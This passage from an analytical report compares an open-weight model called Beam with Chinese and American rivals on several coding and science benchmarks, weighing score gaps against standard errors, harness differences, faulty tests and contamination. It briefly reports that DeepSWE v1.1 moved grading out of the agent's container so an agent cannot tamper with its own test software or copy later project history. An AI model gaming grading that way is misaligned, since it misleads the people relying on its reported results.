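DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fails about 8 of the 89 tasks on average and Beam about 18. At least one agent has solved each task in version 2.1, so Beam could still improve considerably. The test is less useful for ranking the four Chinese models ahead of Beam, because their scores lie within 4.0 points of one another, which is less than one standard error of the difference between the highest and the lowest.

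Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have both moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0, and Vals AI no longer runs version 2.1 on new models. The best model in Snorkel AI's list for version 4.0 scores 64.8, which leaves much more room for improvement than on version 2.1. The maintainers also gave every task the same eight-hour limit. According to Terminal-Bench, the leading models now rarely or never run out of time, which should remove much of the advantage that a fast harness or fast hardware gave on version 2.1.

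## DeepSWE: long software engineering tasks

Four Chinese models lead Beam by 6.6 to 29.8 points on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, compared with 6.5 to 10.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Reflection's October table, Beam and GLM-5.2 are effectively tied on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, with scores of 44.4 and 44.0. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.2, a lead far too large to be due to chance. The gaps are wider on DeepSWE mainly because it is harder, which gives strong models more room to outscore the others.

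### How Datacurve makes the tasks

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, builds training data for coding models. Most of the tasks ask an agent to add a feature to an existing open-source project. *DeepSWE* lists five programming languages: TypeScript, Go, Python, JavaScript and Rust. The tasks come from 91 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its change history). The median repository supplies one task, so a model gains little from knowing any one project well.

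Benchmark makers often build tasks from code changes that programmers have already published. The solutions are then public, so a model may have trained on them. Datacurve has people write new tasks instead, and Epoch AI notes that the solutions are never added to the projects. James Shi, a founding engineer at Datacurve, described the process in a conference talk, *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026). Engineers compete for bounties on a platform called Shipped, and many of them maintain the projects they write tasks for. Datacurve picks active projects with more than 500 stars on GitHub, and experts check that people use them.

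The prompts average 2,158 characters, about half the length of those in SWE-bench Pro, but the reference solutions average 668 lines of code, about five times as many. Agents' solutions change seven files on average. The prompts are meant to state a goal, as one engineer might to another, and leave the agent to work out the changes, though Shi concedes that some still hint at a method.

### Adding an option to SuperJSON

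*DeepSWE*, a page in the manual for the testing tool EvalScope, reproduces part of one task. The agent must add an option called `errorStack` to SuperJSON, a TypeScript library that converts a program's data to text and back. The option controls how the library saves and restores stack traces, which are stored in error objects and list the functions that were running when something went wrong. For example, a user can limit the number of lines or hide file paths. If the user doesn't set the option, the library must treat errors exactly as before.

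This prompt is about 4,000 characters long, nearly twice the average. It specifies details such as what one helper function must return when it receives text instead of a set of options.

The agent starts in a container that has no internet access and holds SuperJSON's code from before the feature existed. The prompt includes an instruction to read the existing error-handling code first. A sensible agent would find where the library saves errors and where it rebuilds them, then add the option in both places. An error can also contain the earlier error that caused it, so the agent has to handle those too. It may write its own tests, though DeepSWE doesn't request them. When it has finished, it commits the work, saving it to the repository's history.

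The testing software extracts the committed changes, applies them to a clean copy of the project and runs tests the agent has never seen. These tests check how the code behaves, so a solution can pass even if it is organised quite differently from the reference solution. The agent gets credit only if the new feature works and the project's existing tests still pass.

An agent that handles ordinary errors perfectly but not the errors nested inside them would therefore probably score zero. Such omissions are common. In about two-thirds of the Claude attempts that Shi's team examined, the model missed part of a multi-part request.

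### What changed in version 1.1

Datacurve released version 1.1 in June 2026 with the same 113 tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes the changes, most of which make cheating harder. Grading now runs in a separate container, so an agent can't change its score by tampering with the test software in its own container. The grader also records every test by name and marks any that don't run as missing or failed. Datacurve removed some unreliable tests and repaired tasks broken by changes to outside software.

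The new version also deletes any project history later than the task's starting point, which prevents an agent from copying the code for any similar feature the project might have added later. Datacurve searched the original projects for such features as of 5 June and found none, so this kind of copying can't have raised scores on the first version.

Ten combinations of model and effort setting have scores on both versions. Their scores changed by 3.3 points on average, some up and some down. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the most, rising from 28% to 37%.

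### Beam's position

The table below applies the unpaired standard error to Reflection's October scores, with 113 tasks. A negative lead means that Beam is ahead.

| Model | Score | Lead over Beam, points | Lead in tasks | Lead in standard errors | Harness and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 44.4 | – | – | – | Harness unknown, effort 512 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Probably mini-swe-agent, max |
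| Qwen3.8-Max | 51.0 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 1.0 | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | 61.0 | 16.6 | 18.8 | 2.5 | Unknown |
| Kimi K3 | 68.0 | 23.6 | 26.7 | 3.7 | Probably mini-swe-agent, max |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.2 | 29.8 | 33.7 | 4.8 | Probably mini-swe-agent, max |

Beam's lead over GLM-5.2 is less than half a task, and a lead that small would need more than 120,000 tasks to be statistically significant. It had disappeared by November, when the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave Beam a score of 43.3. DeepSeek leads Beam by 4.8 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by that much less than once in 100,000 comparisons. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also lead Beam by more than two standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, but Qwen3.8-Max's lead is smaller than that.

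The test conditions for these rows are better documented than those for most of Reflection's table. Datacurve runs every model on its own leaderboard through mini-swe-agent, a simple harness that works with any model. According to Epoch AI, each model attempts the full set four times, and an attempt that runs out of time or overflows the context window counts as a failure. A copy of the June leaderboard, *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, gives GLM-5.2 44% at maximum effort, with a 2-point margin for variation between runs. Reflection's 44.0 probably comes from there, which would fit Pogorelec's statement that some of the rivals' scores came from Datacurve.

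LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*, a collection of published scores, lists 68.5 for Kimi K3 on Datacurve's leaderboard, again at maximum effort. This is close to the 68.0 that Reflection reports, which suggests that the DeepSWE row is correct. The SWE Atlas Codebase QnA row also shows 68.0, which was probably copied there by mistake.

LLM Reference lists the 74.2 as a September score at maximum effort on the same harness, presumably DeepSeek's. This score has less support because the listing doesn't include who ran the test. If DeepSeek ran it, nobody outside the company has confirmed the largest gap in the table. The score is plausible for a leading model, though, since Datacurve measured 74.1 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

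Qwen3.8-Max's score of 51.0 looks low, since Alibaba reported 58.7 for the lighter Qwen3.8-Flash, using the better of its results in two harnesses. Qwen3.8-Max may have run under worse conditions, in which case its real lead over Beam is larger than 6.6 points. Meta's Muse Spark Open, a US open-weight model, is also probably well ahead of Beam. LLM Reference lists a score of 60.0 for it, from a Meta model card dated 15 October, the day Meta released the model.

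Unequal effort is unlikely to explain Beam's deficit, because Reflection tested Beam at the highest setting in its own chart. Effort can make a large difference on this test. GPT-5.5 scored 54% at medium effort and 67% at its highest setting. If Reflection used Mirror CLI as the harness, switching to mini-swe-agent would be more likely to lower Beam's score than to raise it.

### Why the gaps are wider than on Terminal-Bench

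Much of the difference arises because Beam solves about 80% of Terminal-Bench, which limits a rival's lead there to about 20 points, while on DeepSWE a rival could lead by more than 55. The results on the two tests are much more alike in terms of failure rates. DeepSeek's failure rate is 47% of Beam's on Terminal-Bench and 46% of Beam's on DeepSWE. For Kimi K3, the figures are 59% and 58%.

A more careful comparison uses a Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* fits to results from this test. It gives the probability that a model solves a task as

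p = σ(θ − z + c)

where θ is the model's ability, z is the task's difficulty and c is apparently an adjustment for test conditions. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It follows that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − z + c). If one model's odds are twice another's on an easy task, they are also twice as high on a hard one. The same difference in ability produces the widest gap in points when both models solve about half the tasks.

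This accounts for most of DeepSeek's extra lead when applied roughly to whole scores. DeepSeek's odds of solving a Terminal-Bench task are 2.4 times Beam's. The same ratio on DeepSWE would give DeepSeek a score of about 66, a lead of 21 points. The other 9 points could be due to chance, since they are only about 0.8 standard errors after including the uncertainty in both tests.

DeepSWE is hard partly because its tasks are long. Suppose one agent meets each requirement of a task 92% of the time, another does so 97% of the time, and missing any requirement means failure. With three requirements, they would solve 78% and 91% of tasks. With ten, they would solve 43% and 74%. The 92% and 97% rates are invented, but the resulting solve rates are close to Beam's and DeepSeek's scores on the two benchmarks, and the omissions Shi describes would add up in this way. Stanford AIMS Lab has released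 results for individual tasks, so researchers could check whether the gaps are widest on the tasks with the most requirements.

Long tasks are also more likely to reach the limits a tester sets, though this seems to matter less. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* (2026) reports a single run of an older Chinese model in mini-swe-agent. The model solved 15 of the 113 tasks under the strict limit and 19 under a looser one, a difference of 3.5 percentage points.

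Different harnesses can't be the main reason either. Datacurve tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in the same harness at maximum effort, and their scores still differed by about 24 points. A shared harness also doesn't reliably widen the gaps on Terminal-Bench. In Vals AI's tests, Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 grew from 7.3 points to 13.1, but DeepSeek's shrank from 9.6 to 6.7. Shi reports that models did about as well in mini-swe-agent as in their developers' own harnesses, but tested this on only ten SWE-bench Pro tasks, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

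Contamination is harder to assess. If models had memorised some of Terminal-Bench's public tasks, weak models would look better than they are, and a set of new tasks would reveal the real differences. DeepSWE's tasks were new when it came out, but anyone can now download them with the hidden tests and reference solutions. Datacurve also publishes the full record of every attempt behind its leaderboard. A model trained on this material could score well without being better at programming, and Datacurve's search of the original projects couldn't detect that.

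DeepSWE scores have risen fast. *DeepSWE Measuring frontier coding agents*, a copy of the first version's leaderboard, lists Kimi K2.6 at 24%, GLM-5.1 at 18% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 8%. Within months, newer models from the same three companies had reached 68%, 61% and 74%. MiniMax went from 13.3% with M3 in June to 73.7% with M3.1 Flash in October, by its own measurement. Better training on long coding tasks could explain these gains, and it is a likelier explanation than contamination because several companies made them at about the same time. Some of the companies may also have bought practice tasks similar to DeepSWE's, since Datacurve's business is training data. Contamination is still possible, and it could have widened the gaps on DeepSWE if the training data for Beam's rivals included more of the published solutions than Beam's did.

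## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: repairing public code

Beam's highest coding score is 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified, but Reflection's table lists no Chinese model's score on that test. On the first version of SWE-bench Pro, Beam scored 65.5 and GLM-5.2 scored 62.1. This is Beam's largest lead over a Chinese model on any coding test in the table, but at about 1.4 standard errors it is too small to rule out chance, and a different harness could easily erase it. OpenAI has found faults in many tasks in both benchmarks and no longer recommends either.

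### From a bug report to a graded task

Each task in Verified is based on a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. The model gets the text of the report and the project's code as it was just before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

One task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A user had reported that Django's login code queried the database even when there was no username. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the programmer's fix, two lines that stop the login early if the username or password is missing. To solve the task, a model has to find the right function and add a similar check before the query.

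Hidden tests then check the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. For the Django task, such a test might attempt a login without a username and count the queries. Others pass on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to catch fixes that break ordinary logins. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023, and many of its tasks were unfair. Some descriptions were too vague, and some tests rejected correct fixes or failed for reasons unrelated to the code. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and kept 500, which it released in August 2024 in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. All 500 come from 12 Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI runs only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own systems, so the number of tasks can differ between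 testers.

### How Pro differs

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, released SWE-bench Pro in 2025. Like SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark takes its tasks from projects' histories and grades solutions with hidden tests. But its tasks come from both public and private code and require new features, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains. The public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages.

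Pro's tasks are longer than most bug fixes. The Django fix is two lines, while Pro's reference solutions average roughly 130, judging by Datacurve's comparison with its own DeepSWE. Pro's tasks are also harder, with scores falling from Verified to the first version of Pro by 15.4 points for Beam, 23.3 for Inkling and 24.3 for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The table below applies the unpaired standard error to the October scores in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*. A negative lead means the rival is ahead.

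| Test | Tasks | Beam | Rival | Rival's score | Beam's lead, points | Beam's lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 500 | 80.9 | Inkling | 77.6 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Verified | 500 | 80.9 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70.7 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Pro v1 | 731 | 65.5 | GLM-5.2 | 62.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Pro v1 | 731 | 65.5 | Qwen3.8-Max | 67.7 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| Pro v1 | 731 | 65.5 | Inkling | 54.3 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
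| Pro v1 | 731 | 65.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 46.4 | 19.1 | 7.5 |
| Pro v2-Hard | 51 | 77.2 | GLM-5.3 | 84.3 | −7.1 | −0.9 |
| Pro v2-Hard | 51 | 77.2 | Kimi K3 | 88.2 | −11.0 | −1.5 |
| Pro v2-Hard | 51 | 77.2 | Inkling | 56.9 | 20.3 | 2.2 |

When Reflection announced Beam, Constantin compared it with Inkling on SWE-bench Verified, where Beam's lead could easily be due to chance. SWE-bench Pro gives much better evidence that Beam is the stronger of these two American models.

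### Chinese models on Verified

Reflection may have had few recent Chinese scores to list for SWE-bench Verified, since some developers probably stopped reporting their scores after OpenAI abandoned the test in February 2026. Scores for related Chinese models give some idea of how Beam would compare.

In June 2026 the score-tracking site llm-stats listed developers' own results for three Chinese models, in a ranking that Wombatech reproduces. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max scored 80.6, MiniMax M3 scored 80.5, and Qwen3.7 Max, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-Max, scored 80.4. Beam's 80.9 is about level with all three, but Reflection published it four months later.

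By then at least one Chinese model had scored much higher. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4 as of 1 September, measured with mini-swe-agent. The "0813" appears to mark a version from 13 August. The model leads Beam by 15.5 points, or about eight standard errors. The harness could account for some of that gap, but it would have to lower Beam's score a great deal to account for all of it.

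Reflection's table lists a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. That model scored nearly 30 points more than Beam on DeepSWE, so it would probably beat Beam on Verified too. If Reflection had filled the row with current Chinese models, 80.9 would probably have looked weak.

### Beam's lead over GLM-5.2 on Pro

On 731 tasks, Beam's score of 65.5% corresponds to 479 solved and 62.1% to 454, a difference of 25 tasks. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about one comparison in six. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a higher score for Beam, 66.1%, which extends its lead to 4.0 points, or 1.6 standard errors, still less than two.

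Reflection hasn't published task-by-task results, which might show that Beam's lead over GLM-5.2 is too large to be chance. If the two models' successes were unrelated, about 338 tasks would be solved by only one of them. The real number is probably lower, because the same tasks tend to be easy for different models. The lead would reach two standard errors if there were 157 or fewer such tasks, for example 91 that only Beam solved and 66 that only GLM-5.2 solved.

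Even then, the difference might come from the test conditions. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran three OpenAI models in two harnesses, Terminus 2 and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

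All three ran at their highest effort setting. Codex CLI raised their scores by 4.2 to 14.7 points over Terminus 2, and each gain was larger than Beam's October lead over GLM-5.2. It also narrowed GPT-5.4's lead over the nano model from 13.1 points to 2.6. CAIS's result for GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI was still 3.0 points below OpenAI's, even though both used that harness.

GLM-5.2's score of 62.1 probably comes from Z.ai, as its Terminal-Bench score does, so each developer probably tested its own model with its own setup. Beam is somewhat more likely than not to be better than GLM-5.2 on Pro's tasks, but the margin could be close to zero. Qwen3.8-Max's lead over Beam is even smaller, at 0.9 standard errors, and the same caution applies.

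Reflection's table gives no score on this version of Pro for GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On the 51 tasks of v2-Hard, GLM-5.3's score corresponds to exactly 43 tasks solved and Kimi K3's to exactly 45, which is consistent with single attempts. Beam's score falls between 39 and 40 tasks, so it must be an average. With so few tasks, neither model's lead over Beam is convincing alone. But both also beat Beam by more than two standard errors on DeepSWE, so they would probably lead on the first version of Pro as well.

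### Faulty tests in Verified

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, after auditing 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. It chose the tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

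In 49 tasks, a solution passes the tests only if it is written in a particular way that isn't in the description. One of these tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. The task is to add type annotations to the diagrams, which are labels for the kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer chose. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails at the import, before the tests check any diagrams.

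In another 26 tasks, the tests cover work that the description doesn't request. For example, a single change to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three separate problems in one function. The task description covers only one of the problems, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had various other faults.

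The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. The audit would have missed most tests that are too lenient, since a model tends to pass those. The 82 faulty tasks are still 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every task except these would score 83.6%.

Six of the top ten models in the June ranking, from five companies, scored between 80.4 and 80.9, just below that figure. Beam's score is at the top of this range, which makes it hard to interpret. If Beam failed all 82 faulty tasks, it solved about 97% of the others, and its score of 80.9 understates how well it repairs code. If it passed many of the faulty tasks, it failed a good number of the fair ones.

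Stronger models have passed 83.6, however. The other four in the June top ten, all Claude models from Anthropic, scored between 87.6 and 95.0. Claude Opus 5 leads Vals AI's September list with 97.0, so it failed only 15 of the 500 tasks. Unless Vals AI changed the tests, it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible. Some of these tasks may be less unfair than the reviewers thought. A strong model can sometimes guess a function's name from the style of the surrounding code, as OpenAI acknowledges in the pylint case. A model could also pass by remembering the original fix.

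SWE-bench Verified can no longer separate the best models. The top three on Vals AI's list are within four tasks of each other, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases.

### Solutions in the training data

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One, again from Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had later added this parameter, around version 4.1, and concluded that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

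OpenAI then searched for contamination systematically. For every task in Verified, it gave GPT-5 the description, the tests and the original fix. GPT-5 had 15 turns to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details of the task, and it could change its approach after each reply. One judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't given away too much.

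All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. For the Django login problem, GPT-5.2 was given the task's identifier and a hint about the missing username, and it wrote the exact fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint hadn't mentioned. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from the code behind a task in Astropy, an astronomy library. Gemini 3 Flash was given only an identifier and produced the description of another Django task and its fix, including the line numbers.

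These examples are hard to explain unless the models were exposed to the solutions in training. They don't show how many points that exposure adds, because a model may reproduce a memorized fix that it could have written anyway. OpenAI reports that models do better on tasks that were in their training data, because that data includes details the task descriptions leave out, but it doesn't estimate the gain in points.

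OpenAI's search also doesn't show whether contamination favours Beam or its Chinese rivals, since it covered only American models, none of which are in Reflection's table. Beam was probably trained on many of the solutions too. Django's current code contains the two-line login fix, so a training set of public code most likely includes it. Reflection's filter removed training tasks that closely matched an evaluation, but it wouldn't have kept Django's own code out of pretraining. Datacurve avoids this particular problem in DeepSWE by having people write new tasks.

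OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to drop the benchmark. The technology news site The Decoder points out in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better, especially open models. The evidence is still persuasive, because OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones and published examples that anyone can compare with the public code.

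### Faults in Pro

When OpenAI stopped using Verified, it recommended Pro as a replacement. The same search had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. This is the best argument for preferring Pro, but it applies to the models of early 2026. Developers have had access to Pro's public tasks ever since, and newer models may have memorized more of them.

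OpenAI later also audited Pro and withdrew its recommendation. The leading score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews.

In one review, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

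The true share could be higher, because the other 445 tasks had no second review. It could also be a little lower, because the engineers consulted the filter's analysis before settling on a label, which may have influenced some of them. Even so, the two reviews agree well enough that Pro seems unlikely to be a clean test.

Many of Pro's faults resemble those in Verified, such as tests that require details the task doesn't state, and task descriptions that omit or misstate what the tests require. These faults mostly lower scores. Some Pro tasks also have tests that check too little, so incomplete solutions pass and scores rise. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

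Such faults could either hide or create a lead like Beam's over GLM-5.2. If 219 tasks are broken and neither model passes any of them, Beam's 479 successes all come from the 512 sound tasks, for a score of 93.6%, compared with 88.7% for GLM-5.2. That 4.9-point lead would be about 2.8 standard errors, which is convincing. But models clearly do pass broken tasks. The leading model solved 80.3% of all tasks, or about 587, so if 219 are broken, at least 75 of its successes were on broken ones. Beam's 25-task lead could therefore come entirely from tasks where it happened to choose the name a test required, or where a test checked too little and accepted unfinished work.

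A benchmark with this many faults can still rank models roughly correctly. The repairs to Terminal-Bench covered a similar share of its tasks and changed the ranking only a little. Beam leads Inkling by 11.2 points and Nemotron 3 Ultra by 19.1, and would probably still lead both after a similar repair of Pro. It might not still lead GLM-5.2, because the Terminal-Bench repairs raised some scores much more than others.

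Hidden tests also don't measure how a model reaches its solution. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, adopted Pro on OpenAI's advice. Its *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that an early version of its SWE-1.6 model scored 11% higher on Pro than the previous model. But the new model tended to overthink and to check its own work too often, which Pro doesn't penalise. Such habits would increase bills and waiting times for a company choosing between Beam and GLM-5.2. Reflection's case for Beam is largely that it uses fewer tokens, which a Pro score doesn't measure.

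## Science and knowledge questions

Reflection claims that Beam's scores on advanced reasoning tests are comparable to GLM-5.2's, at a fraction of the compute. The scores are comparable on GPQA Diamond, where they differ by between one and two questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Beam scores 4.3 points lower, a gap of nearly three standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance. CritPt has so few problems that it could reveal only a very large difference.

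### The questions and the grading

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. It has 2,500 questions, written by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, and the organisers kept only those that leading models of the time got wrong. In one published example, the model must say how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most questions need a short, exact answer, and the rest are multiple-choice. Another language model usually grades the final answer against the correct one, so good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer earns no credit. The scores compared here are for models without tools such as web search or code execution.

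GPQA Diamond consists of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Each has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. People with doctorates, or working towards them, wrote the questions. The Diamond set contains those that two other experts answered correctly and that most skilled non-experts got wrong, even with web access. Grading only requires checking whether the model's letter matches the correct one.

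CritPt contains problems written by physicists that resemble small research projects in their fields. According to Artificial Analysis, an official server grades the answers, which can be numbers, formulas or Python functions. Developers can't train on the solutions because they are not public, unlike the answers to the other two tests, which anyone can obtain.

### Beam's scores

The table below applies the unpaired standard error to the scores on Reflection's scorecard. It assumes that every model answered the roughly 2,150 text-only questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

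| Test | Beam | Rival | Rival's score | Beam's deficit, points | Deficit in questions | Deficit in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.2 | GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 4.3 | 92 | 2.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.2 | GLM-5.3 | 42.3 | 6.1 | 131 | 4.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.2 | Kimi K3 | 46.9 | 10.7 | 230 | 7.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5 | GLM-5.2 | 91.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
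| GPQA Diamond | 90.5 | GLM-5.3 | 91.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90.5 | Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 1.1 |

On GPQA Diamond, Beam missed about 19 questions and GLM-5.2 about 17. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about four comparisons out of five. Even Kimi K3's lead of six questions could easily be chance.

GLM-5.2 leads by 4.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance less than once in 250 comparisons. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would probably strengthen this evidence. For example, if there were 500 questions that only one of the two models got right, GLM-5.2's lead would be about 4.1 standard errors.

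Differences in test conditions are also a less convincing explanation for the score gap here than on the coding tests. A model without tools needs no harness, which removes the largest source of uncertainty on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro. The prompt, the grading model, the effort setting and the limit on answer length can still differ. Z.ai let GLM-5.2 write up to 163,840 tokens per answer, according to FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*, a copy of Z.ai's notes on the model. Beam would have lost some correct answers under a much tighter limit, but Reflection ran it at a high effort setting and had good reason to let it finish.

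### Which questions the models answered

The size of Beam's deficit on Humanity's Last Exam depends on whether both scores cover the same questions. The 40.5 that Reflection lists for GLM-5.2 almost certainly covers only the questions without images, because Z.ai reports text-only scores by default and marks full-set scores with an asterisk, which the 40.5 lacks. Reflection evidently took this score and GLM-5.2's 91.2 on GPQA Diamond from Z.ai, since both match AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*, a copy of Z.ai's results table.

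Beam can't accept images, so the text-only set is the natural choice for it too. It is hard to believe that Reflection instead ran all 2,500 questions and counted those with images as failures, because that would have understated its own model's score by about six points in a table meant to promote it. In that case, Beam's 36.2% would be 905 correct answers, which is about 42% of the text-only questions and slightly better than GLM-5.2.

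Kimi K3 accepts images, and its score may cover the full set, including image questions. If it does, Kimi K3's lead over Beam is less certain than 7.2 standard errors would suggest. However, image questions could account for the 10.7-point gap only if they were far easier for Kimi K3 than text questions.

Both scores are for models without tools. With tools, GLM-5.2 scored 54.7 on Humanity's Last Exam in Z.ai's table, 14.2 points higher than without them. Comparing that 54.7 with Beam's 36.2 would make Beam's deficit look like 18.5 points instead of 4.3.

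### Why the tie on GPQA Diamond is weak evidence

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its main index on 4 September, a month before Reflection published its scorecard, because leading models had saturated it. Beam scored 90.5, so a rival could lead it by at most 9.5 points. GLM-5.2 leads by 0.7 points. If that were the true difference, a test would need about 13,600 questions for the lead to reach two standard errors.

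Comparing the odds of a correct answer explained most of the difference between Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and it helps here too. GLM-5.2's odds on Humanity's Last Exam are 1.20 times Beam's. At the same ratio on GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 would lead by only 1.4 points, or about three questions. The table below repeats this calculation for the other two rivals.

| Rival | Odds compared with Beam's, Humanity's Last Exam | Lead this predicts on GPQA Diamond | Actual lead |
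|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 1.20 times | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.29 times | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 times | 3.2 | 3.0 |

All three actual leads are within a point of the prediction, and the standard error is nearly three points. One would therefore expect a tie on GPQA Diamond even if Beam were as far behind GLM-5.2 in ability as it appears on Humanity's Last Exam. The tie rules out a large deficit, but Beam could still be moderately behind.

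Older Chinese models also show how little a high GPQA score guarantees. These scores come from Z.ai's table, as AlphaNeural reproduces it:

| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 40.5 | 91.2 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 41.4 | 90.0 | 13.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.7 | 90.1 | 12.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | 37.0 | 93.0 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 4.6 |

MiniMax M3 beat GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond but scored less than a fifth as high on CritPt. The CritPt gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPQA Diamond's multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, since a model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the others, which it can't do on CritPt.

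### What CritPt can show

GLM-5.2's score of 20.9 on CritPt corresponds to 73 successes in 350 attempts, which fits 70 problems with five attempts at each. The other seven scores in Z.ai's table, including those of the American models, also fit that pattern. All eight scores probably come from Artificial Analysis, whose CritPt evaluation Reflection also used for Beam. The test conditions for Beam and GLM-5.2 are therefore probably more alike on CritPt than on any other test in Reflection's table.

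The small number of problems cancels much of that advantage. With 70 problems, GLM-5.2's score has a standard error of 4.9 points for single attempts, and repeated attempts reduce it only somewhat. By the unpaired formula, a Beam score between about 9% and 36% would be within two standard errors of GLM-5.2's. If Beam were behind by the same odds ratio as on Humanity's Last Exam, it would score about 18%, or two problems fewer than GLM-5.2.

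Beam's results on the other two tests don't narrow that range much. Qwen3.7-Max did slightly better than GLM-5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, but it scored 7.5 points lower on CritPt. Unless Beam's CritPt score was very high or very low, it can't show whether Beam matches GLM-5.2, so that has to be judged mainly by Humanity's Last Exam.

### Qwen and DeepSeek

On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3.7-Max leads Beam by 5.2 points, or 3.5 standard errors, so the lead of its successor, Qwen3.8-Max, over Beam in Reflection's table would not be surprising on that benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3.7-Max is half a point behind Beam, which is effectively a tie.

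If DeepSeek V4.1 Flash performs like the older DeepSeek V4 Pro on scientific questions, Beam competes with it much better there than on long programming tasks. V4 Pro leads Beam by 1.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and trails it by 0.4 on GPQA Diamond, and both differences could be chance. Outside the coding and tool-use tests, Beam beats two of V4.1 Flash's six scores.

### How far "comparable" is fair

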